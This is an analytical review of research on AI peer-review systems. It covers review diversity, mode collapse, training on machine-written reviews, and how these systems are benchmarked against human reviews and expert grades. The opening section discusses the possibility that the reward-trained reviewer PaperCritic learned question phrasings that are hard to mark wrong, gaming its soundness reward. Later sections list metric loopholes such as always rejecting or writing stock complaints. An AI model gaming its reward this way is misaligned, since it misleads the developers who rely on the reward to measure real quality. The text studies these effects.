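PaperCritic may have learned useful caution. A reviewer that can't tell whether a claim is false should ask for evidence instead of declaring it false, as good human reviewers do. The points with these phrases were sound more often and matched the references more often. The second result matters more, because the matcher is supposed to reject broad questions. PaperCritic's recall also doubled during reinforcement learning, when it should have fallen if the model had merely learned to ask vague questions.

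The other reading is that PaperCritic found a form that is hard to mark wrong. A question asserts very little. Consider two versions of a comment on the compression paper:

> The loss in accuracy grows from 1 point to 4 as the model gets larger, so the method will fail at the sizes claimed in the abstract.

> The abstract promises a method for any model size, but it is unclear that the results carry over to larger models. Can you provide results at 8 billion parameters?

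The first comment is unsound if the reviewer has misread the accuracy figures or drawn too strong a conclusion. The second is sound as long as the abstract makes the promise and the larger models are missing. With the percentages from the earlier example, leaving out the accuracy figures raises the chance of being right from 40% to about 54%. Every paper lacks countless pieces of evidence, and a comment that correctly identifies one of them has a true premise, so the substantiveness model is the only safeguard against requests for evidence that hardly matters.

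A difference between two sets of instructions adds to this worry. The instructions GPT-5.4 used to label the dataset included a rule that polite question wording does not excuse a false premise. The printed instructions for the soundness model that supplied the reward omit this rule. That model learned from GPT-5.4's judgements and may have picked up the rule from examples, but its agreement with GPT-5.4 was only modest, and training could have reinforced questions that it judged too leniently.

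Both readings are probably partly right. Caution would explain why PaperCritic asks more questions, but not why nearly three quarters of its points contain the same two words, since "could the authors show" would be just as cautious. Trait hitchhiking could explain the repetition, because a wording that is slightly more common than the alternatives can become even more common, even if the words add nothing.

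The complaints about notation show that a pattern can also spread when it is associated with worse points. In one of them, the proposed correction to an equation is identical to the original. The complaint names the definition and quotes the formula, so it looks well grounded, but the criticism is empty. The reward applies to whole reviews, so a point like this becomes more likely whenever the other seven points in the review are good enough.

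Ryu and colleagues leave the causes of this narrowing, and ways to prevent it, to future work. To help separate the two readings, someone could rewrite PaperCritic's questions as statements and its statements as questions, keeping the content the same, and grade both versions. If the grades changed with the wording, the reward would favor the question form itself. If they stayed the same, the points with "can you" would be better because of their content.

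## How alike machine-written reviews are, within and across papers

Ryu and colleagues could see how often PaperCritic writes "can you" only by comparing its reviews of many different papers. Other groups have also measured how alike machine-written reviews are, but they don't all compare the same things.

| Comparison | What high similarity means |
|---|---|
| One model reviews one paper several times | Extra runs add little |
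| Different models review one paper | A panel of models is worth less than its size suggests |
| One model reviews different papers | The reviews depend little on the paper |

Only comparing reviews of different papers directly tests for boilerplate. Suppose a reviewer never reads the paper and picks five complaints at random from a list of 40 that would fit almost any paper. Two of its reviews of the invented compression paper would share 5 × 5 ÷ 40, or about 0.6, complaints on average. Pairs of human reviewers at ICLR 2020 shared about 0.5, so this reviewer would look almost as varied as a human panel. But its reviews of different papers would also share about 0.6 complaints on average, which would show that its complaints don't depend on the paper.

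### Repeated reviews of one paper

In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) describe a prompted system in which several agents search the literature, look for missing comparisons and question the paper's claims before another agent writes the review. To measure variety, they generated three reviews of the same paper and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

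> Review diversity score = 1 − average cosine similarity between the reviews

If the three pairs of reviews had similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the score would be 0.3.

| Reviewer | Review diversity score |
|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.01 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.02 |
| Other prompted models and systems | 0.20–0.26 |
| ScholarPeer | 0.31 |
| Human reviewers | 0.43 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned reviewers suffer from severe mode collapse, which would mean that they write nearly the same review every time. This is hard to reconcile with Dycke and Gurevych's finding that only about 27% of DeepReviewer's points reappeared after harmless edits to a paper. The embeddings that Goyal and colleagues used to compare reviews may explain the difference. Models of that type normally process at most 512 tokens, while DeepReviewer's reviews averaged 2,156 words and open with a long summary.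 Unless Goyal and colleagues split the reviews up, their similarity score would mostly reflect how alike the summaries are. Each CycleReviewer output contains several simulated reviews, which would also make whole outputs look more alike.

Fine-tuning can evidently also make a model's reviews more varied, even if they remain less varied than human reviewers' own. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, used the same formula with a different embedding model that could take in whole reviews. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 0.075 before any training as a reviewer, while OpenReviewer, a version of the same model fine-tuned on the work of thousands of human reviewers, scored 0.170. OpenReviewer's reviews of different papers were also less alike than the original model's.

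The human score of 0.43 isn't quite comparable with the others either, because it is based on reviews by different people, while each system's score is based on reviews by that same system. A closer human equivalent would be a comparison of two reviews by one person who had forgotten the paper before reviewing it again.

### Different models on one paper

Combining several models may not give a conference as much variety as human reviewers do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Machine reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The gap widened, relative to the variation between papers, when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries were not the main cause. Both models had the same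 prompt, which probably explains some of the similarity.

Scores can be compared meaningfully only within one study, because Goyal and colleagues used different embedding models and papers from the group that reported a similarity of 0.811. On Goyal and colleagues' scale, that similarity would be a diversity score of 0.19, far below their score of 0.43 for human reviews.

Other comparisons had similar results. Gusev cites *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that model-generated reviews are more similar to each other than human reviews are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that different AI reviewers of *Nature* family papers shared 20.9% of their criticisms, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers.

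Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, measured what this costs when a panel scores papers. On 1,404 conference submissions, eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If n reviewers make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then

> Equivalent number of independent reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

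Suppose the correlation r is 0.3 for models and 0.1 for people. Eight models are then worth 8 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.6, independent reviewers, and three people are worth 3 ÷ 1.2, or 2.5. These values are invented, but their ratio fits Mueller's finding that the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. With r at 0.3, adding models could never make the group worth more than about 3.3 independent reviewers.

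### When agreement is a good sign

Reviewers can also agree because they have found the same real flaw. For example, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point when several human reviewers had also raised it. Better reviewers may agree more, since two perfect reviewers asked for a paper's five worst flaws would give the same list.

Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers have different expertise, so their errors partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data are likely to share biases. In their simulation, the models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If the models agreed mainly because they recognised the same qualities as human reviewers, their correlation with human scores should be higher, although noise in the human scores also lowers it.

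The eight models in Mueller's panel each agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but their errors were still correlated. However, Mueller compares the models with human judgements, so a real flaw that all eight models noticed and the humans missed could count as a shared error. Clearer evidence comes from the panel's omissions, since the eight models' pooled reviews still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Agreement among models may well make a criticism more credible, but it is little evidence that the panel has found everything important.

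### One model across many papers

Baumann and colleagues also compared each model's reviews of different papers. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470, compared with 0.553 for Claude's reviews and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's.

The models also reused exact phrases. The GPT reviewer's most common one, "if not, can you comment on", appeared in its reviews of 13.3% of papers, and Claude's, "how does the method handle", in its reviews of 21.7%. No phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. Thousands of people wrote the human reviews, so one person's favourite phrase would barely affect these figures, but an author or area chair who reads one model's reviews of many papers would notice the difference. These phrases only begin a question, so "how does the method handle" could introduce a precise question about the compression paper's layers or a stock question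 about noisy data.

The difference was much smaller among real reviews. A commercial detector had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully machine-written. The flagged reviews had an average similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The people who submitted the flagged reviews presumably used various models and prompts, and the comparison group included reviews written with some help from AI. A conference that used one trained reviewer for every paper would be closer to the simulation.

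Reviews can also become more alike because the papers do. Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite the 60 papers in response to machine reviews, without any new experiments. The rewritten papers' abstracts and introductions were more similar to each other (0.529, up from 0.497), and so were GPT-5.1's reviews of them (0.657, up from 0.646). The machine reviewers also scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. A test of whether training has made a reviewer more repetitive should therefore use the same papers before and after training.

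### Training on machine-written reviews

Ho and colleagues ran the most careful test of how training data affects the similarity of reviews. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then had it review papers from ICLR 2024. They trained four successors from this first reviewer on 2024 reviews, varying only how many of those reviews were the first reviewer's own and how many came from the conference. Each successor then reviewed the same 2,000 papers three times.

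| Machine-written share of training reviews | Rating entropy | Distance between reviews of one paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | Below 2.31 | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Entropy is high when a reviewer uses many ratings about equally often. A value of 2.31 bits is equivalent to using 5.0 ratings equally, and 2.18 to using 4.5. Entropy was lowest for the successor trained on 33% machine-written reviews. In that case 43% of ratings were a 6, compared with 33% for the successor trained on no machine-written reviews. The successors also became less harsh. Where a human reviewer had given a 3, the successor trained on no machine-written reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 55% of cases, and the one trained only on machine-written reviews did so in 69%.

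The distance between reviews of one paper is Goyal and colleagues' diversity score under another name. It fell steadily, by about 11% in all.

The spread is the measure most relevant to boilerplate:

> Spread = average squared distance between each paper's review embedding and the average embedding of all papers

Every embedding has length 1, so the spread is almost exactly 1 minus the average cosine similarity between reviews of different papers. That similarity rose from about 0.391 to 0.421, and more than 80% of the change had occurred by the time a third of the training reviews were machine-written. The embeddings cover whole reviews, including summaries of papers on very different subjects, so the criticisms could have become much more alike without changing the spread much.

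Ho and colleagues publish one example, two reviews of a paper about generating videos. The successor trained only on conference reviews listed four weaknesses. Two were that the method is a straightforward extension of an earlier system, INR-GAN, and that a comparison with VideoGPT is missing. The other two, that the paper doesn't discuss its limitations or applications in detail, would fit most papers. The successor trained only on machine-written reviews listed two weaknesses. It wrote twice that the method combines existing ones and three times that the results are "not convincing enough". One complaint mentions Table 1, which would help the review on a test for grounding. We can't tell from one example how common such reviews are, but it is consistent with the measurements.

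Sampling temperature may explain this. Ho and colleagues generated reviews at a temperature of 0.6. In the earlier example, 30% of human reviewers write that the compression paper's experiments are limited, and the rest are split equally among fourteen specific problems. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would write the generic sentence 59% of the time at this temperature. A successor that learned perfectly from that model's reviews would write it 91% of the time at the same temperature. Ho and colleagues measured much smaller changes in the same direction.

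A second round of training suggests that the loss of variety builds up but is reversible. Ho and colleagues took the successors trained on 0% and 33% machine-written reviews and trained each again. When the new data contained machine-written reviews, the reviewer that had already learned from some ended up 3% to 8% less varied than the other on the same-paper measure. When the new data contained only conference reviews, the two ended up about equally varied.

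They also tried to restore variety without retraining, by shifting the model's internal activations towards those associated with conference reviews. For the successor trained only on machine-written reviews, the spread across papers rose slightly, from 0.579 to 0.585, but the distance between reviews of the same paper fell further, from 0.142 to 0.132. A developer who measured only one of these could easily misjudge whether the adjustment had worked.

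All of this work used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how training with a reward changes a reviewer. It is still relevant because some reward-trained reviewers learn from text that language models wrote or reworded. For example, language models reworded the human reviews in DeepReview's dataset, and GPT-5.2 wrote most of PaperCritic's reference points.

### Overlap at real conferences

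Embeddings can't tell whether two reviews raise the same problem or merely sound alike. Gusev's method of matching single criticisms can, and Gusev applied it to nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews, along with reviews from other conferences and several journals. The measure is

> Critique overlap = problems raised in both reviews ÷ problems raised in the review with fewer

If one review raises six problems, another raises eight and they share one, the overlap is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. The table compares the two most recent ICLR rounds. Gusev sampled both while reviewers and authors were still discussing the papers.

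| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| New problems from a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Reviewers still mostly raised different problems in 2027, but the overlap had risen by more than three quarters in a year.

Gusev used MELD, a detector of machine-written text, to see whether AI was involved, comparing pairs of reviews of the same paper. Pairs in which MELD flagged both reviews overlapped more than pairs in which it flagged neither, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024 and 2025 and 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points.

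Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that flagged reviews simply go to papers with more obvious flaws. Gusev also tested two other explanations:

- **Style:** Reviews written in one machine style might be easier to match. A language model therefore rewrote pairs of human reviews from before ChatGPT. Polishing the wording raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting from an outline of the reviewer's criticisms raised it by 0.9. Both are well below the gaps in real reviews.
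- **Detector error:** MELD might flag people who make common criticisms in any case. Gusev treated the 45% of ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest MELD scores as if they were flagged. They overlapped less than the others in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and only 0.2 points more in 2023. A second detector also found positive gaps in recent ICLR reviews, of 2.2 and 5.4 points.

The gap is therefore probably real, but AI may not have caused it, because people who use AI may differ from those who don't. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human-written reviews that a model had only polished.

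Detected AI use doesn't explain the whole rise, because the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some reviewers may take ideas from a chatbot and put them in their own words, which a text detector can't identify. In 2027 ICLR also changed its review form to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have directed reviewers towards the same main problems. Gusev measured the effect of an earlier change to the form, but not of this one.

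Gusev's results are evidence of repetition rather than boilerplate. When Gusev counted only criticisms that name something concrete in the paper, such as a table or dataset, the overlap rose just as much, from 11.1% to 20.6%. Embeddings of ICLR reviews of different papers in the same area changed little over the years. That is compatible with the small difference Baumann and colleagues found. If 60% of reviews were machine-written, both reviews would be machine-written in 36% of pairs, and an extra similarity of 0.019 in those pairs would raise the overall average by only about 0.007.

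Between 2020–2022 and 2027, requests about the scope of experiments rose from 13% to 18% of all ICLR criticisms, and requests about statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%. This shift could reflect more boilerplate, because stock complaints are common in the two categories that grew. But good criticisms are also common there, and the counts don't separate them from the stock ones.

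### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how a reward changes repetition across papers. Ho and colleagues changed the training data, Baumann and colleagues used general-purpose models, and most of the flagged reviews in Gusev's data probably came from ordinary chatbots. Ryu and colleagues did compare PaperCritic before and after reinforcement learning on the same papers. However, they counted only three patterns and tested only the full reward.

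The comparison would need several copies of one fine-tuned reviewer, each trained with a different reward, and reviews of the same papers from every copy at the same temperature. ITF-IDF could measure how often each comment recurs across papers if every review had the same number of comments. Replacing the names of methods and datasets with placeholders would also help, since "the novelty of TDM is limited" is the same complaint whatever the component is called.

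Ryu and colleagues have already trained versions of PaperCritic with parts of the reward removed, which could be used to test whether rewarding validity alone favours criticisms that fit any paper. If it does, the version without the matcher should repeat criticisms across papers more than the full version does.

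## How trained reviewers compare with human reviewers and acceptance decisions

An automated reviewer can write something different about every paper and still be wrong about most of them. To find out how good its reviews are, researchers compare them with human reviews and with conference acceptance decisions. Either comparison could make a poor reviewer look good.

| Comparison | What it measures | How a poor reviewer could do well |
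|---|---|---|
| Rating error | Distance from the average human rating | Give every paper a middling rating |
| Rank correlation | Whether the model orders papers as people do | Judge by topic or polish |
| Decision accuracy | Share of accept or reject decisions the model predicts | Reject everything |
| Overlap of criticisms | Share of human criticisms the model also makes | List many common complaints |
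| Judge-model win rate | How often a language model prefers the review | Write in a style the judge likes |
| Expert grading | Whether specialists find each criticism correct and important | Make only a few safe points |

### DeepReviewer and a reviewer that always rejects

Zhu and colleagues tested DeepReviewer-14B on 652 papers from ICLR 2024 and 634 from ICLR 2025. It predicted 68.8% of the 2025 decisions correctly, more than any other system they tried. But ICLR accepted 31.1% of those papers, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right 68.9% of the time.

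| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DeepReviewer | 64.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, always rejecting | 56.3% | 68.9% |
| F1, DeepReviewer | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| F1, always rejecting | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation, DeepReviewer | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The published figures are consistent with averaging the F1 scores for accepted and rejected papers, so the table uses that average for both reviewers. Rank correlation is undefined for a reviewer that gives every paper the same rating.

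DeepReviewer predicted decisions about as well in 2025 as in 2024. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it accepted about 55% of the accepted papers and rejected 71% of the rejected ones in 2024, compared with 44% and 80% in 2025. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, was 63% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, while always rejecting would score 50% in both years. DeepReviewer therefore has a modest ability to predict decisions, which is hard to see from plain accuracy when a conference rejects most papers.

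Its ratings are also only slightly more accurate than giving every paper the mean rating. Its squared error on ICLR 2025 was 1.34. Always answering with the mean would give 1.44 if the human averages varied as much as at the whole conference (a standard deviation of about 1.2). Every other system in the comparison had an error of about 2 or more, though some still ranked papers reasonably well and just rated them too high. The AI Scientist's reviewer, run with DeepSeek-R1, had an error of 4.77 but a rank correlation of 0.32, higher than the 0.27 of the largest CycleReviewer in the test.

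### How well human committees predict each other

In 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and the two disagreed on about 23% of papers. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 23%. A reviewer that rejected every paper would therefore have matched either committee's decisions on about 77% of papers, about as often as the two committees agreed with each other.

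Balanced accuracy distinguishes a human committee, at about 67%, from a policy of always rejecting, at 50%. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 69% for a reviewer that combines five reviews by OpenAI's o4-mini, and 66% for human committees. It also reports an F1 of 0.62 for the automated reviewer and 0.49 for the committees, but the human figures come from NeurIPS and the model's from ICLR, and F1 depends on the acceptance rate. If half of the NeurIPS papers had been good enough to accept, a committee that accepted the same shares of good and bad papers would have had an F1 of 0.60.

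Baumann and colleagues compared human reviews with reviews that a detector had labelled machine-written, using 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that had at least one of each. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time. For the machine-written reviews, the figure was 71%. The area chairs had access to both kinds of review, which makes this comparison fairer than most. But papers usually had fewer machine-written reviews to average. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two of each kind, the figures were closer, at 80% for human reviews and 75% for machine-written ones.

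Leniency also affects accuracy, and it varies widely between models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers, and the share rated weak accept or higher ranged from 7% to 99%. A developer can correct leniency by moving the threshold for acceptance. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.66, and this disagreement is harder to fix.

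### The same reviewer on different test papers

ReviewRL's squared error of 2.59 on ICLR 2025 papers isn't directly comparable with DeepReviewer's 1.34, because Zeng and colleagues tested ReviewRL on papers whose average ratings were spread roughly evenly over the scale. Zhu and colleagues tested DeepReviewer on a random sample, so most of their papers were rated near the middle.

Suppose a reviewer raises its rating by 0.3 points for each point that a paper's average human rating is above the mean, and lowers it by 0.3 for each point below. Suppose its ratings also contain random error with a variance of 0.5.

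| | Random sample | Spread-out sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of human averages | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Squared error | 1.21 | 2.09 |
| Correlation with human averages | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The same reviewer has a larger error and a higher correlation on papers whose scores are more spread out. Published results follow this pattern. The 7-billion-parameter DeepReviewer had an error of 3.45 and a rank correlation of 0.54 on ReviewRL's test papers, while the larger DeepReviewer had an error of 1.34 and a correlation of 0.40 on its own test papers. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at ordering papers, so its higher correlation probably comes from the difference in test papers.

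Some systems had also trained on papers that others used for testing. Zeng and colleagues kept ICLR 2025 out of ReviewRL's training data, but DeepReviewer's training data included 9,247 of that year's 11,672 submissions. DeepReviewer had therefore probably seen most of the test papers and their reviews. This makes ReviewRL's lower error more impressive, and may help explain the one ranking measure on which DeepReviewer did better.

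Zhu and colleagues compared their model with CycleReviewer, which was trained on ICLR 2024 reviews, possibly including reviews of some of the test papers. Any overlap would have favored CycleReviewer, but there is little sign that it had memorized those reviews, since its error was about the same for 2024 as for 2025, which it had not been trained on.

Weng and colleagues reported a decision accuracy of 74.2% for the largest CycleReviewer, compared with 75.4% for a single human reviewer. CycleReviewer's result is better than it looks beside DeepReviewer's, because a reviewer that gave every paper the same verdict would be right only about 53% of the time in this test. That baseline is inferred from GPT-4o's scores, which are almost exactly what such a reviewer would get. The human reviewer also had an advantage, because the chairs had read that reviewer's report before deciding.

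A test set can also make decisions easier to predict by including a larger share of outstanding papers. *ReviewerToo* (2025) uses 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, including every oral and spotlight (the two highest categories of accepted paper) but only 300 of the 3,115 ordinary acceptances. Orals and spotlights make up 66% of the accepted papers in this set, compared with 16% at the conference. Predicting rejection for every paper would be 54.5% accurate on the test set and 68.2% accurate on all submissions.

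### Expert grades for single criticisms

These numbers don't measure whether the criticisms are any good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, has the most thorough evidence on that question. It used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals whose human reviews were public, along with the version the reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, none of them specially trained as reviewers, reviewed the same versions. Each worked as an agent that could open the paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. The instructions allowed at most five criticisms, with quotations as evidence.

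Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours grading 2,960 human and machine criticisms. They first judged whether each criticism was correct and clear. If it was, they graded its significance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence was sufficient. A criticism needed a 2 for significance to pass all three tests. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

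| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer is statistically significant, while the other two models are about level with that reviewer. All three models made more mistakes than the best human, but scientists rated their correct criticisms as more significant. The scientists agreed less on significance than on any other grade. When two of them graded the same criticism, they agreed on its significance 60% of the time and on its correctness 86% of the time.

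The team thinks that limiting the models to five criticisms made the evaluation stricter for them. The limit could equally have helped them, because a model limited to five criticisms leaves out minor points, while human reviewers also list typos. The best human reviewers wrote about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as equal to or better than the best human review in 48.6% of cases.

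To measure overlap, the team paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each pair made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, and corrected the totals for its error rate. The criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two humans and 5.1% of mixed pairs. The sixfold difference between AI and human pairs is partly due to length. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2, and longer reviews produce many more pairs that don't match. A human criticism averaged roughly 0.3 matches in another human's review, and an AI criticism about 0.9 in another model's, so the difference per criticism is closer to threefold.

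The three models together commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83% of a human reviewer's criticisms, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that a human had raised. Scientists judged 82% of these correct, so a score based on overlap with human reviews would penalise many valid criticisms.

The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory involved, keeps this information internally and does not expect authors to release it. A request for more documentation would suit almost any paper, and a reviewer has to know the field to see when it doesn't matter. The AI reviewers also often said something was missing when the paper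 contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper has an equation to correct it.

Nobody has graded a reviewer trained with rewards on anything like this scale. For PaperCritic, seven experts compared two reviews each.

### Trained reviewers on CoCoReviewBench

*CoCoReviewBench*, also from May 2026, does include trained reviewers, though all were trained by supervised fine-tuning. It contains 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and tries to correct two faults in human reviews before using those reviews as references.

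Human reviews are incomplete. One reviewer comments on about 5 of the benchmark's 23 categories, and all of a paper's reviewers together cover about 9, so the benchmark scores a model only in the categories those reviewers covered. Human reviews also contain mistakes, so when the authors or another reviewer dispute a comment, a language model judges who was right from the area chair's summary. This filter is unreliable for disputes with authors, where human checkers agreed with its decisions for 80% of accepted papers but only 50% of rejected ones.

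GPT-5-Mini then graded the reviews from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference from a human reviewer of the same paper.

| Reviewer | Agreement with references | Thoroughness | Grounding | Verifiability | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | −0.17 | +0.28 | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.17 |
| CycleReviewer-70B | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.55 | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| OpenReviewer | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.31 | +0.37 |
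| GPT-5.2 | +0.36 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.78 | +0.32 |

CycleReviewer and OpenReviewer wrote more clearly than human reviewers but were less precise about which part of the paper was at fault. This would be expected if imitation favours the average criticism. DeepReviewer, whose training examples included reasoning and evidence from the paper, was better grounded than human reviewers. *CoCoReviewBench* attributes such differences to reasoning, and general-purpose reasoning models mostly did well on grounding too.

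All three trained reviewers agreed with the references less than a human reviewer did, even though their training data probably included many of the test papers. GPT-5.2 did best, but a judge from the same model family may have favoured it.

### What the criticisms are about

Reviewers can also differ in which faults they notice. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) sorted the weaknesses in reviews of ICLR 2026 papers into 14 themes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with other methods, while human reviewers complained more often about how much computing the methods needed. The themes are too broad to separate stock complaints from specific ones. For example, a bare request for more baselines falls under the same theme as a complaint that names the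 missing method and explains why it matters.

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Human reviewers rated orals higher than ordinary acceptances, but none of the models did. A reviewer that mostly checks for common faults could produce this result, because it has no way to recognise an exceptional paper. However, human ratings also help decide which papers become orals, which could explain part of the difference.

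Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, compared human reviews with those of their own prompted system, which reads each paper in three passes before writing. When listing weaknesses, human reviewers put more weight on novelty and clear writing, and the system put more on whether the claims were valid. The system also made fewer general remarks about the paper as a whole. Neither this study nor Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's tested a trained reviewer.

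### Human reviews or a language model as the standard

Teo and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating similarity to human reviews as the goal. Of the four systems they compared, AgentReview, which simulates reviewers, authors and chairs, wrote the text most like human reviews. But the scores that a language model inferred from its reviews correlated only weakly with the human scores (rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.20). Teo and colleagues' own system wrote text much less like human reviews on most measures, but its inferred scores correlated better with the human scores (0.33 to 0.57).

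Their system was also much better at finding errors. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers, and it found over 70% of the ones in the papers' main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this advantage came from its Claude model, since another system improved a lot when they gave it the same model.

*CoCoReviewBench* also reports that the smaller CycleReviewer, a trained reviewer, scored above human reviewers on the word-overlap score ROUGE-L, while GPT-5.2 scored far below them. The order reversed when a judge compared the content.

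Scoring reviews by how well they match human reviews can also favour generic text. In the earlier example, 30% of reviewers make the stock complaint that the compression paper's experiments are limited, and 5% raise each specific problem. With four reviewers, at least one makes the stock complaint 76% of the time, and at least one raises a given specific problem 19% of the time. The stock complaint is therefore about four times as likely to match a human review, even if both criticisms are correct.

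Habits that reviewers share are a bigger problem than random disagreement, because they favour one kind of text and don't average out over many papers as random disagreement does.

When there are no human reviews to compare with, another language model usually judges the reviews. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking compare DeepReviewer's reviews with those of prompted systems, and it rated DeepReviewer's better than those of OpenAI's o1 for 88% of ICLR 2024 papers. The same Gemini model had checked the comments in DeepReviewer's training data, so the judge had helped shape the text DeepReviewer learned from. DeepReviewer's lead was also much smaller on technical accuracy, where it won 25% of comparisons, lost 12% and tied the rest.

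The automatic benchmark from the *Nature* family study shows how far a judge can drift from experts. It uses a language model to apply the scientists' three tests. Before its release, candidate judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Yet the benchmark passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 75% and 53%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro 53% and 50%. A developer who relied on the benchmark would therefore put GPT-5.2 36 percentage points ahead of Gemini, when the scientists' judgments put it 10 points ahead.

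Planted errors avoid both problems because the tester knows the right answer, but they may be easier to find than real ones. On papers that authors withdrew because of a mistake, Teo and colleagues' system identified the stated mistake only 16% of the time, or 26% under a looser rule. A reviewer trained only to find contradictions would also earn no reward for mentioning a missing experiment.

Authors can also judge the criticisms of their own papers, but they have an interest in the result. In Teo and colleagues' user study, authors agreed with 92% of the strengths the system listed and 68% of the weaknesses. Those who found a review harsher tended to rate it less helpful.

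Expert grading is the best of these standards for judging individual criticisms, but it took almost six hours per paper in the *Nature* family study, which is too slow to use as a reward. Experts can still grade a sample of the policy's reviews during training to check whether the reward is rising faster than the quality of the criticisms.
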